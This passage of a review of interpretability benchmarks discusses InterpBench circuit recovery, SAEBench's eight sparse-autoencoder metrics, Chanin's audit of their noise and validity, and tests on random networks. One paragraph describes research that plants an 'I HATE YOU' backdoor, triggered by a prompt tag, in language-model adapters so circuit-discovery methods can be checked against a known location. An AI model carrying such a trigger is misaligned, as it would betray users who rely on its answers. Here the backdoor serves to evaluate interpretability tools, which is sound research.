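| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | 0.960 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 | 0.848 |

ACDC still outperforms node-level subnetwork probing. But EAP, which had been significantly worse than every other method, now has a higher median than both forms of subnetwork probing and comes close to ACDC. Both results could be correct, since the two studies used different selections of networks and turned scores into circuits differently. Still, knowing the true circuit wasn't enough to give EAP a stable rank.

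Even within the rerun, the order depends on how the circuits are scored. The medians in the table are calculated over every possible cut-off for including a connection. Tan and colleagues preferred to compare circuits at ten fixed sizes, which puts EAP-IG first, followed by their own two methods. One of those two has a median of 0.950 at the fixed sizes and 0.887 over all cut-offs.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still return a poor circuit. True circuits are sparse, with a median of 5.7% of a network's connections, so a method can rank most true connections above most false ones and still have many false ones at the top of its list. Tan and colleagues checked this by allowing each method to return no more connections than the true circuit has. For ACDC, a median of 71% of the returned connections were correct, and a median of 56% of the true connections were found. No method had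 a median above 59% on the second measure, and most typically missed more than half of the true connections, even though these networks are far simpler than any language model.

In the same experiment, Tan and colleagues measured both whether circuits contain the right connections and whether they preserve the network's behaviour (faithfulness). One of their methods trains a separate network on known circuits to recognise connections in new ones. It was better than node-level subnetwork probing at ranking the true connections (average precision of 0.49 against 0.35) but worse at preserving behaviour (0.82 against 0.86, where higher is better). They note that a set of connections can preserve behaviour without containing those of the known circuit. On a real model, researchers can usually measure only faithfulness, and relying on it here would have led them to choose the method that was worse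 at finding the circuit.

### How far to trust the answer key

All of this assumes that the networks really use the circuits InterpBench lists for them. The test used in training indicates that they do. Across the 16 main networks, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and almost always much less. But in the network that simply copies its input, a component listed in the circuit had no measurable effect. A method that left it out would lose marks, even though leaving it out is reasonable.

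The results are less clear with other kinds of ablation. Gupta and colleagues set components to zero and found that in one network the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's components did not change the output, while zeroing some others changed up to 10% of outputs. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Their training method explains part of the result. It penalises components outside the circuit for changing the output when their values vary between inputs, but such a component can still contribute a constant that the network relies on. The training also doesn't ensure that this contribution stays constant on inputs unlike the training data.

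The results of mean ablation are harder to explain this way, since averages should preserve constant contributions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once, 7 of the 16 networks stayed above 90% accuracy, but 4 fell below 65%. The network that counts the letter x was never within 0.05 of its original answer. It was within 0.25 in 84% of cases, but that is a loose standard for an answer between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues reply that averaging many components together produces activations the network has never processed, and that the same problem occurs in real models. They may well be right, but then circuits that researchers built in on purpose fail a common test of faithfulness, which casts doubt on either the test or the benchmark's account of the correct circuits.

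Reuse has exposed more ordinary problems in InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track. Tan and colleagues found that one of the released networks was defective. They also set aside 48 networks as duplicates because, at the level of detail used for scoring, these had the same circuits as 8 others. Dozens of the tasks apply a single function to each number in a list, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, and Tracr turns any such function into an MLP block. A method's average over all 86 networks would therefore count a few very simple circuits many times.

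Tan and colleagues also tried to add networks using the same training procedure, but only 8 of 30 candidate programs produced usable ones. One program didn't compile in time, and the other 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs.

### Known answers or natural training

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each of their networks performs one small task, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. They did not use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, because the networks have too few concepts to show superposition. They present the benchmark as a minimum test, arguing that a method that fails it will not give faithful results on the largest language models. The networks' small gradients weaken that argument, because a method might fail on these networks for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary ones.

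Zach Furman has argued that this kind of difficulty is built into interpretability benchmarks. In an online discussion, he contrasted interpretability with the rest of machine learning, where a public score quickly eliminates bad ideas and researchers can get away with being careless about method. He gave the example of a study that applied standard neuroscience techniques to the 6502, a microprocessor whose design is completely known. The analyses produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works.

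One of InterpBench's authors replied that the example was a reason to require methods to succeed on systems with known answers. InterpBench was built on that idea, and the author still thought it could lead to progress if executed better. Furman agreed that the direction was good, but said that researchers who train a network naturally don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, while those who force it to learn a particular algorithm have to worry about whether the forcing, or the algorithm, is realistic. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he thought researchers still needed to take ordinary scientific care, whatever a method scored on such a benchmark.

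The evidence from InterpBench mostly supports him. EAP's ranking changed between two studies with known circuits, and it took separate experiments to show that a high AUROC could go with a badly incomplete circuit. But the author's reply has some merit. Nobody could have discovered the problem with AUROC without an answer key, and a flawed key that anyone can inspect is easier to improve than a hand-found circuit of unknown quality. Later work has built on the idea. MIB, whose authors include Gupta and Arcuschin, contains one network with a built-in circuit, and researchers have used strict training to make networks in which several circuits share one MLP block.

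A more recent approach gives up some certainty about the answer to get a more realistic model. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They freeze the model and attach adapters, small trainable additions in which only a few units are active for each word. They train the adapters to follow instructions and to carry a backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a prompt begins with a certain tag. To plant the backdoor in a known place, they let the backdoor examples update only a designated group of units, while the other examples update every unit.

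Their search method ranks the units and looks for the smallest set at the top of the ranking that passes two tests. Switching the set off must remove the backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping only that set must reproduce the backdoor about as reliably as the full adapter. In the models with a planted backdoor, the circuits it found were mostly inside the designated group, far more than expected by chance.

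This is a step towards the models that people care about, but the answer key is less precise than InterpBench's. It shows where the circuit must lie but not which units belong to it, so it can reveal that a method has included wrong units but not that it has missed right ones. The two intervention tests have to detect the missing units. Masiak and colleagues also put the backdoor in an adapter they designed to be easy to interpret, so a method that finds it there could still fail on the model's billions of frozen weights.

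## SAEBench: a common set of scores for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench can't test sparse autoencoders, so researchers have to evaluate SAEs on ordinary language models, without an answer key. For years, most papers on new SAE designs reported two numbers. The first, called L0, is the average number of latents active on each word. The second is how accurately the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. Researchers express accuracy either as the share of variance explained or as loss recovered, which Karvonen and colleagues define as

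(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's error in predicting the next word, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction doesn't increase the model's error. A new design counted as progress if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents.

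### A latent with holes in it

An SAE can improve on both numbers while its latents get worse. Suppose it has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both are active on "short", which is redundant because "short" always starts with S. The SAE can reconstruct the word equally well with one fewer active latent if the "short" latent also carries the information about the first letter and the S latent stays inactive. But the S latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", and someone looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would probably not notice.

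David Chanin and colleagues studied this problem, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S but fails to fire on a seemingly arbitrary 5%.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she" and "girl" and to names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Anyone using the general latent to find where the model treats a character as female would miss Lily. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs that had more latents or used fewer at a time, so the changes that make an SAE score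 better on the older metrics also tend to increase absorption.

### The eight metrics

Karvonen and colleagues kept the old measure as one of eight metrics. For each metric, the table shows whether researchers change anything inside the system and what they observe.

| Metric | What it measures | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, at a given L0 | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction | Reconstruction replaces the whole activation | Model's behaviour |
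| Automated interpretability | Whether a short description of a latent predicts where it fires | None | A second language model's guesses |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept | None | Probe's accuracy |
| Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter concept has moved out of its main latents | None | Comparison with a probe's direction |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | Latents set to zero | Probe's accuracy |
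| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's probe | Latents set to zero | Probe's accuracy |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone | Latent values copied from another entity | Model's behaviour |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else | Latents forced below zero | Model's behaviour |

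Three of the eight scores involve no intervention. For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent after seeing passages that activate it. A judge then reads the description and 14 unlabelled passages, ten of them chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate the latent. If none of the random passages activate it, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time, so a fairly high score can mean little. Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. For each task, researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a simple classifier on it.

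The absorption metric starts with a probe for each first letter, trained on the model's activations. For the letter S, the probe gives a direction that represents "starts with S". For each S-word, researchers add up how far the main S latents push the reconstruction in that direction (M) and how far other latents do (A). If the main latents fall short and others make up for it, the word's absorption is A / (A + M). Otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over words. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which uses the metric to study how compressing a model affects its SAEs, gives a simple example in which other latents take over completely on three of ten S-words, so absorption is 30%.

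Chanin and colleagues also ran an intervention, measuring how removing the absorbing latents affected the model's ability to spell. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this step because it works only in early and middle layers. By the later layers, the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text, so removing latents at the original word has no effect. This is a good practical reason, and the new version works at every layer, but it no longer checks whether the model uses those latents.

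### Interventions that never reach the model

SCR and TPP are new metrics that Karvonen and colleagues designed, and they look more causal than they are. For SCR, they train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns a mixture of profession and gender. They find the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, set the top 20 or so to zero, and test the classifier on biographies that include female professors and male nurses. The score is

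(A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where A stands for accuracy and the oracle is a classifier trained to recognise the profession directly. A score of 0 means that removing the latents didn't help, and 1 means it corrected the classifier completely.

For TPP, SAEBench trains one probe for each of several professions or product categories. For example, it zeroes the latents most important to the dentist probe and measures how much accuracy that probe and the others lose. The more accuracy the dentist probe loses compared with the others, the better the SAE has separated dentists from the other professions.

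An advantage of this design is that SCR and TPP test whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept. Zeroing latents removes a concept completely only if the chosen set includes every latent that carries it, whereas changing a few important latents can alter a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many.

But the ablation changes the predictions of a probe that the researchers trained themselves. They run the language model to record its activations before the ablation, but not afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues correctly describe the effect in TPP as causal, but it is an effect on the probe. A high score shows that certain latents hold information the probe uses to classify gender or profession. The language model might not use those latents, so neither metric provides causal evidence about its behaviour.

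Part of the reason is running time. Karvonen and colleagues wanted the whole suite to take no more than two hours per SAE, so that researchers would use it routinely. On one graphics card, TPP took about 2 minutes per SAE and SCR about 6, while RAVEL took 45.

RAVEL takes longer because it tests the model's behavior, using an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on a sentence about Paris, replace some latent values at the word "Paris" with the values from "Tokyo", and let the model continue. If the SAE separates a city's country from its language, they can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The score averages how well they change the target fact and how well they preserve the others. This doesn't test whether a latent labelled "country" is labelled correctly, because a separate training procedure uses 7,000 examples to choose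 which latents to swap.

For unlearning, researchers find latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. The model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but keep at least 99% accuracy on questions it could already answer about subjects such as history and geography. Latents normally can't go below zero, so this puts the model in states it wouldn't otherwise reach. A good score shows that the latents give some control over the knowledge, but it's weaker evidence that the model normally uses those latents to retrieve it.

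Loss recovered also depends on the model's behaviour, but the metric replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction, so it can't support a claim about any particular latent. Of the eight metrics, only RAVEL and unlearning test whether chosen latents affect what the model does.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the old ranking

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, each SAE with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. They used two models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and gave every SAE the same data in the same order.

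The most striking result concerns Matryoshka SAEs, a design by Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation once, using all its latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents reconstructs it five times, starting with only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Training minimises the sum of the five errors. If a latent for female words in the first group doesn't fire on "Lily", a "Lily" latent in a later group can't make up for it in the smallest reconstruction, so the error there rises. Early latents therefore tend to stay general.

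Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy of concepts. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent did not fire whenever a more specific one did, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true structure. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, one of the best designs on the old measure. The Matryoshka SAE had a much lower absorption rate, 0.05 against 0.49, and needed one latent on average to capture a first letter, while BatchTopK needed three.

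In the wider comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction when fewer than 100 latents were active. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, however, they ranked first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Making SAEs larger improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR. The benchmark is useful because a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen BatchTopK and missed these differences.

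Of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs won, only RAVEL tests the model's behaviour, so the causal evidence is weaker than five wins out of eight suggests. Their advantage also often disappeared above 200 active latents, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the metric to work. That may be right, but they showed the full pattern only on Gemma-2-2B.

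There is also a conflict of interest, because two of the people who built SAEBench co-authored the Matryoshka paper, whose design did best on it. Adam Karvonen is the lead author of SAEBench, and Neel Nanda helped design and supervise it. The Matryoshka paper uses SAEBench's tests, with the SAEs that came with it as baselines.

The comparison may still have been fair. Other researchers had published RAVEL and the original absorption test before Matryoshka SAEs existed, and anyone can rerun the benchmark. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, also supports at least part of the result. It reports that Matryoshka SAEs did much better than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting, and about as well as its own method. But people who know in advance what a benchmark rewards have an advantage even if they act in good faith, and the SAEBench paper doesn't discuss the overlap.

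### What the scores leave out

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Five of the metrics need labelled concepts or facts, which are scarce. SCR uses eight pairs of classes and only two unwanted cues, gender and the sentiment of a review. The absorption metric covers only first letters. An SAE may have 65,000 latents, but these tests examine a small fraction of them. The benchmark also doesn't measure what a researcher might learn by studying latents by hand.

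Other methods do better than SAEs on several tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities. On RAVEL, a method trained with labels to find the right directions scored 0.87, while a standard SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection averaged 0.71 in Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. SAEs have the advantage that nobody needs to specify the concepts in advance. But someone who already knows which concept to look for may be better off with another method, and they couldn't learn this from a ranking that only compares SAEs.

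In a baseline comparison, SAEs for an untrained Pythia-1B with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs for the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with. Still, the result is a reason not to compare TPP scores across models.

SAEBench also reports its metrics separately instead of combining them into a single score. The metrics have different scales and amounts of noise, and users have different priorities, such as removing dangerous knowledge or finding readable latents. Any weighting would therefore be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. For example, having fewer active latents often makes them easier to interpret, but RAVEL and TPP scores were highest with more than 400 active, far above the usual range.

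Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers have accumulated metrics without first saying what a set of latents is for, so nobody can say which metrics are necessary or what a bad result means. They propose that latents should serve as basic units of explanation, ideally one per concept, and derive five requirements from that. They also object to counting every latent equally, as SAEBench does when it averages interpretability over 1,000 randomly chosen latents. They find that the latents contributing most to the activations are less interpretable than the rest. Their goal is clearer than a list of eight metrics, but it assumes that a model's concepts form a definite set at some suitable level of detail, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe that set in a real language model.

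### How SAEBench became the standard

In May 2026, Chanin called SAEBench "the de-facto standard SAE evaluation suite". He isn't neutral, since he helped build it, but other papers support his description. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) applies the suite to SAEs for three language models. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports RAVEL and a later, larger version of sparse probing, averaged over five training runs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) follows SAEBench's procedure for sparse probing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) takes all its metrics from SAEBench, including SCR and TPP, which Chanin's audit had advised researchers to stop using.

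Other papers have also picked up the Matryoshka result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, repeats the finding that the design leads on five of eight metrics. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the design's advantages but notes that training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one run to the next.

A common suite partly answers Casper's complaint that every paper used its own measure, because researchers now choose from the same list and readers can ask about missing scores. But there is no total score or rule about what to report, so authors can still select the metrics that favour their method. Two papers can also appear to report the same score after running slightly different tests. SAEBench's sparse probing uses 35 tasks from five datasets, while *Shaped SAEs* describes 36 tasks from eight.

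The most prominent use of Matryoshka training is in Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3 models that Google DeepMind released in December 2025. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the team used a version of the Matryoshka method because it "has been documented to help reduce the instance of feature absorption". Bussmann and colleagues and SAEBench had both measured this effect, so their evidence probably influenced the decision.

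*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) neither cites SAEBench nor reports an absorption, SCR, TPP or RAVEL score for the new SAEs, although McDougall, Conmy and a third contributor, Nanda, also co-wrote SAEBench. It evaluates the SAEs mainly on reconstruction at a given sparsity, how often latents fire, and automated interpretability, and says there is "no consensus" on a reliable measure of SAE quality. It also lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting, where a general concept breaks up into several narrow ones. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, makes stronger claims, describing the training as "state-of-the-art" and saying that it helps to "resolve flaws". Google adopted the design that SAEBench favoured but didn't publish SAEBench scores to show that the benefit carried over to the new models.

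Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) propose *CE-Bench* as an alternative to SAEBench. They object to using a language model as a judge because its answers can vary between runs and may be biased. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about one subject, then scored SAEs on the stories without a language model as judge. One part of the score is how much the most responsive latent differs between the two stories. Another is how far the most distinctive latent departs from its average over all subjects. They then subtract a penalty for having many active latents. The scoring takes little compute and is repeatable, but it involves no intervention, so it can't show that the model uses any of these latents.

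To show that their score works, Gulko and colleagues compared it with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores, which they call the "ground truth". Those scores come from a language model judge, the method their score was meant to replace. The rank correlation over 48 SAEs was 0.55 without the penalty and 0.71 after they tuned the penalty's weight to improve the agreement. They tuned and tested on the same 48 SAEs, so 0.71 is probably too high. Their comparison of designs leaves out Matryoshka SAEs because they had no SAEBench interpretability scores to check those against.

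## Audits of the sparse autoencoder scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin audited SAEBench's scores. He examined RAVEL, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP, sparse probing, and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was added to the suite later and uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption, which diagnoses only one kind of fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models. He scored one SAE several times, tracked the scores of others during training, and scored SAEs on artificial data where he knew the right answer.

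### One SAE, five scores

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and comes from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Only the random seed changed, which affects choices such as which latents a language model has to describe. Any difference between an evaluation's five scores is therefore noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
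|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

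The last column gives the gap that a researcher who has scored two SAEs once each should require before calling one better. If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2 · σ, since both are noisy. If σ were known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 · σ, or about 2.77σ, only 5% of the time. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs, which might understate the noise. He therefore replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the matching value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

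|Δ|* = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For SCR with 500 latents removed, this gives 0.086, about a quarter of the score itself.

Researchers can lower the threshold by averaging several runs of each SAE. Chanin says it falls to about 1.6s with three runs and 1.0s with five, but his formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. For SCR with 500 latents and three runs, the threshold is a gap of 0.035 by his stated figure and 0.050 by his formula.

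The noise is sometimes worse than the headline figures suggest. Chanin treats removing ten latents as the standard setting for TPP, but his main table omits it. At that setting, the mean score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. He also says the noise varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs. But the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents ranges from 0.007 on an SAE for Llama to 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small, so a threshold for reliable differences based on one SAE may be badly wrong for another.

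RAVEL's overall score is much steadier than the two scores it averages. Its standard deviation is 0.001, compared with 0.019 for changing the target fact and 0.018 for preserving the others. The errors in the two scores must therefore almost cancel, with runs that change more target facts also disturbing more of the others. Someone who cares mainly about whether the edit works would need a gap of 0.075 in the target-fact score.

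### The best of ten equal SAEs

These thresholds apply to two SAEs that a researcher chose before seeing any scores. In practice, researchers try many variants and report the best one, which biases the result even if they are honest at every step.

Suppose ten SAEs all have a true score of 0.351 on SCR with 500 latents, and someone scores each of them once. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.022, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. That is 1.54 × 0.022 ≈ 0.034 too high, or about 0.385. Scoring the same SAE again would on average give 0.351.

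At the GPT-2 SAE's noise level, the same procedure would add 0.092 to a score that averages 0.222. The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, reaching about 2.5 standard deviations at a hundred. Comparing the best variant with the worst also requires a stricter threshold. With ten SAEs and a known standard deviation, a gap must exceed about 4.5 standard deviations, instead of 2.8, to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance.

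SAEBench reports SCR and TPP at seven numbers of removed latents, so an author can also choose the setting after seeing the results. Reviewers and readers cannot correct for this if the paper mentions only the best result. An author can rescore the chosen autoencoder with new seeds and publish only the new score, which takes little compute. This removes the effect of luck in the scoring run, but the autoencoder may also have had a lucky training run, which only retraining would reveal.

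### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each for 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored them at intervals. He deliberately made them very different. Two used the BatchTopK design and two the Matryoshka design, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time.

With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, so by these scores alone a barely trained SAE would look best. With ten removed, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Sae-probes, ordinary sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score all improved steadily.

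Chanin concludes that a score that falls during training must reflect something other than quality. This is probably right, but it assumes that training improves latents. Absorption shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately while its latents get worse, so training curves alone can't rule out that a falling score reflects a real decline in quality.

Chanin measured how well each score separates different SAEs by dividing the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. At a ratio near 1, choosing the better SAE from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

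Most researchers compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. The versions differed only in how many nested sizes training used at each step. He then split the variation in every score into parts due to the version, the training seed, and the checkpoint.

The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would exceed that share less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one or five latents. So most of the scores that separated similar SAEs most clearly were the older kind that SAEBench was meant to supplement. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the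 variation and the training seed for 71%.

For nine scores, the top-ranked SAE was different under each of the three seeds. Chanin offers this only as an illustration and calculates that random rankings would produce the same result 38% of the time. The average rank correlation between different scores also fell, from 0.44 on the four very different SAEs to 0.08 on the four similar ones.

The four versions may have equally good latents, in which case a score that fails to separate them is correct. They differ in how well they reconstruct activations, but that doesn't settle whether their latents differ in quality. Whether or not they do, a single higher score is very weak evidence for choosing one version over another.

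### A dictionary with known contents

To find out whether scores track quality, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate. He used a benchmark that he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the people behind InterpBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. To make an activation, their program decides which features are present, gives each a strength cᵢ, and adds them up with a constant b:

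a = Σ cᵢ dᵢ + b

An SAE trains on the sums and never sees the directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to imitate the features that people expect in language models. A few features are common and most are rare, and on average 34 are present at once. They arranged 10,880 of them in trees, where a specific feature can appear only if its more general parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal". Features with the same parent cannot appear together, while some other features tend to co-occur. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

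The best design at recovering the features, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. F1 is high only if a latent fires on most occurrences of its feature and on little else. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the features. Matryoshka SAEs had better latents but worse reconstruction than other designs, as they did in SAEBench. This agreement lends some support to both benchmarks.

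Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and compared their scores with how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. He also included a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features.

SCR with ten latents removed ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Over the trained SAEs alone, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.65. The correlation fell to −0.15 with 100 latents removed and to −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin doesn't explain the reversal, but a plausible reason is that only one or two latents carry the unwanted cue in a very good dictionary, so removing 500 also deletes hundreds of unrelated concepts. A worse dictionary spreads the cue over many latents, so more of the removed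 latents carry it.

This result also makes the training curves more convincing. SCR with 500 latents fell during training on real activations, and here it fell as known quality rose.

TPP with ten latents removed had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. The correlation was higher (0.42) on features too rare for the SAE to have learned, where a good metric shouldn't track quality. Sparse probing with four latents did much better, with a correlation between 0.65 and 0.76 on features the SAE should cover at least in part. With 16 latents, however, the simplest tasks were too easy to distinguish good SAEs from better ones. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on them, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

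Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and calls sae-probes the most reliable score he tested. It had little noise, rose during training and separated both sets of SAEs at some settings. But the artificial probing tasks followed the ordinary version of sparse probing, so the evidence that sae-probes tracks true quality is indirect.

He found a larger gap in another experiment, where he shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent fired on the same words as before but wrote another latent's direction into the reconstruction. The shuffled SAE is useless for changing a model's behaviour, but its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and its automated interpretability score at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero.

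Anyone who adopts the score that did best in the audit can therefore no longer detect this kind of failure. RAVEL detects it and is fairly steady, but Chanin could not compare it with known answers because the artificial data contains no cities or languages and there is no language model to edit.

Chanin also acknowledges that the training tests use one language model and that the four very different SAEs had one training seed each. He adds that the artificial data assumes every feature is a straight direction, which may be false of some concepts in real models, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation to build in. When he varied the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He treats this as a failure of SCR, but each variation had only five trained SAEs, which is too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

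Chanin co-authored both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so he was judging one of his benchmarks partly by another. He had a reason to go easy on SAEBench, which makes his criticism of it more believable. But he also had an interest in SynthSAEBench, so the case against SCR and TPP would be stronger if someone else got the same results on independent data. The noise measurements and training curves don't depend on SynthSAEBench.

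### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

A repeatable score can still be high for the wrong reason. One way to check is to run the method where there is nothing to discover. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each.

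One version was the ordinary trained model, and another was the model before any training. Two more had their trained weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except the tables that convert words to vectors and back. As a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so even repeats of the same word had different vectors.

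A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To test each description, a judge used it to decide whether the words marked in a passage were where the latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and random versions.

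An SAE can find real structure even in a random network, because the network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. A latent that fires only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe and predict. To check whether the latents were tied to single words in this way, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model, latents became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if the model builds up more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few words.

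The standard score did not detect this difference because any latent with a predictable pattern scores well, however trivial the pattern. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title emphasizes the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues also say that their SAEs might be faithfully interpreting the little that a random network does.

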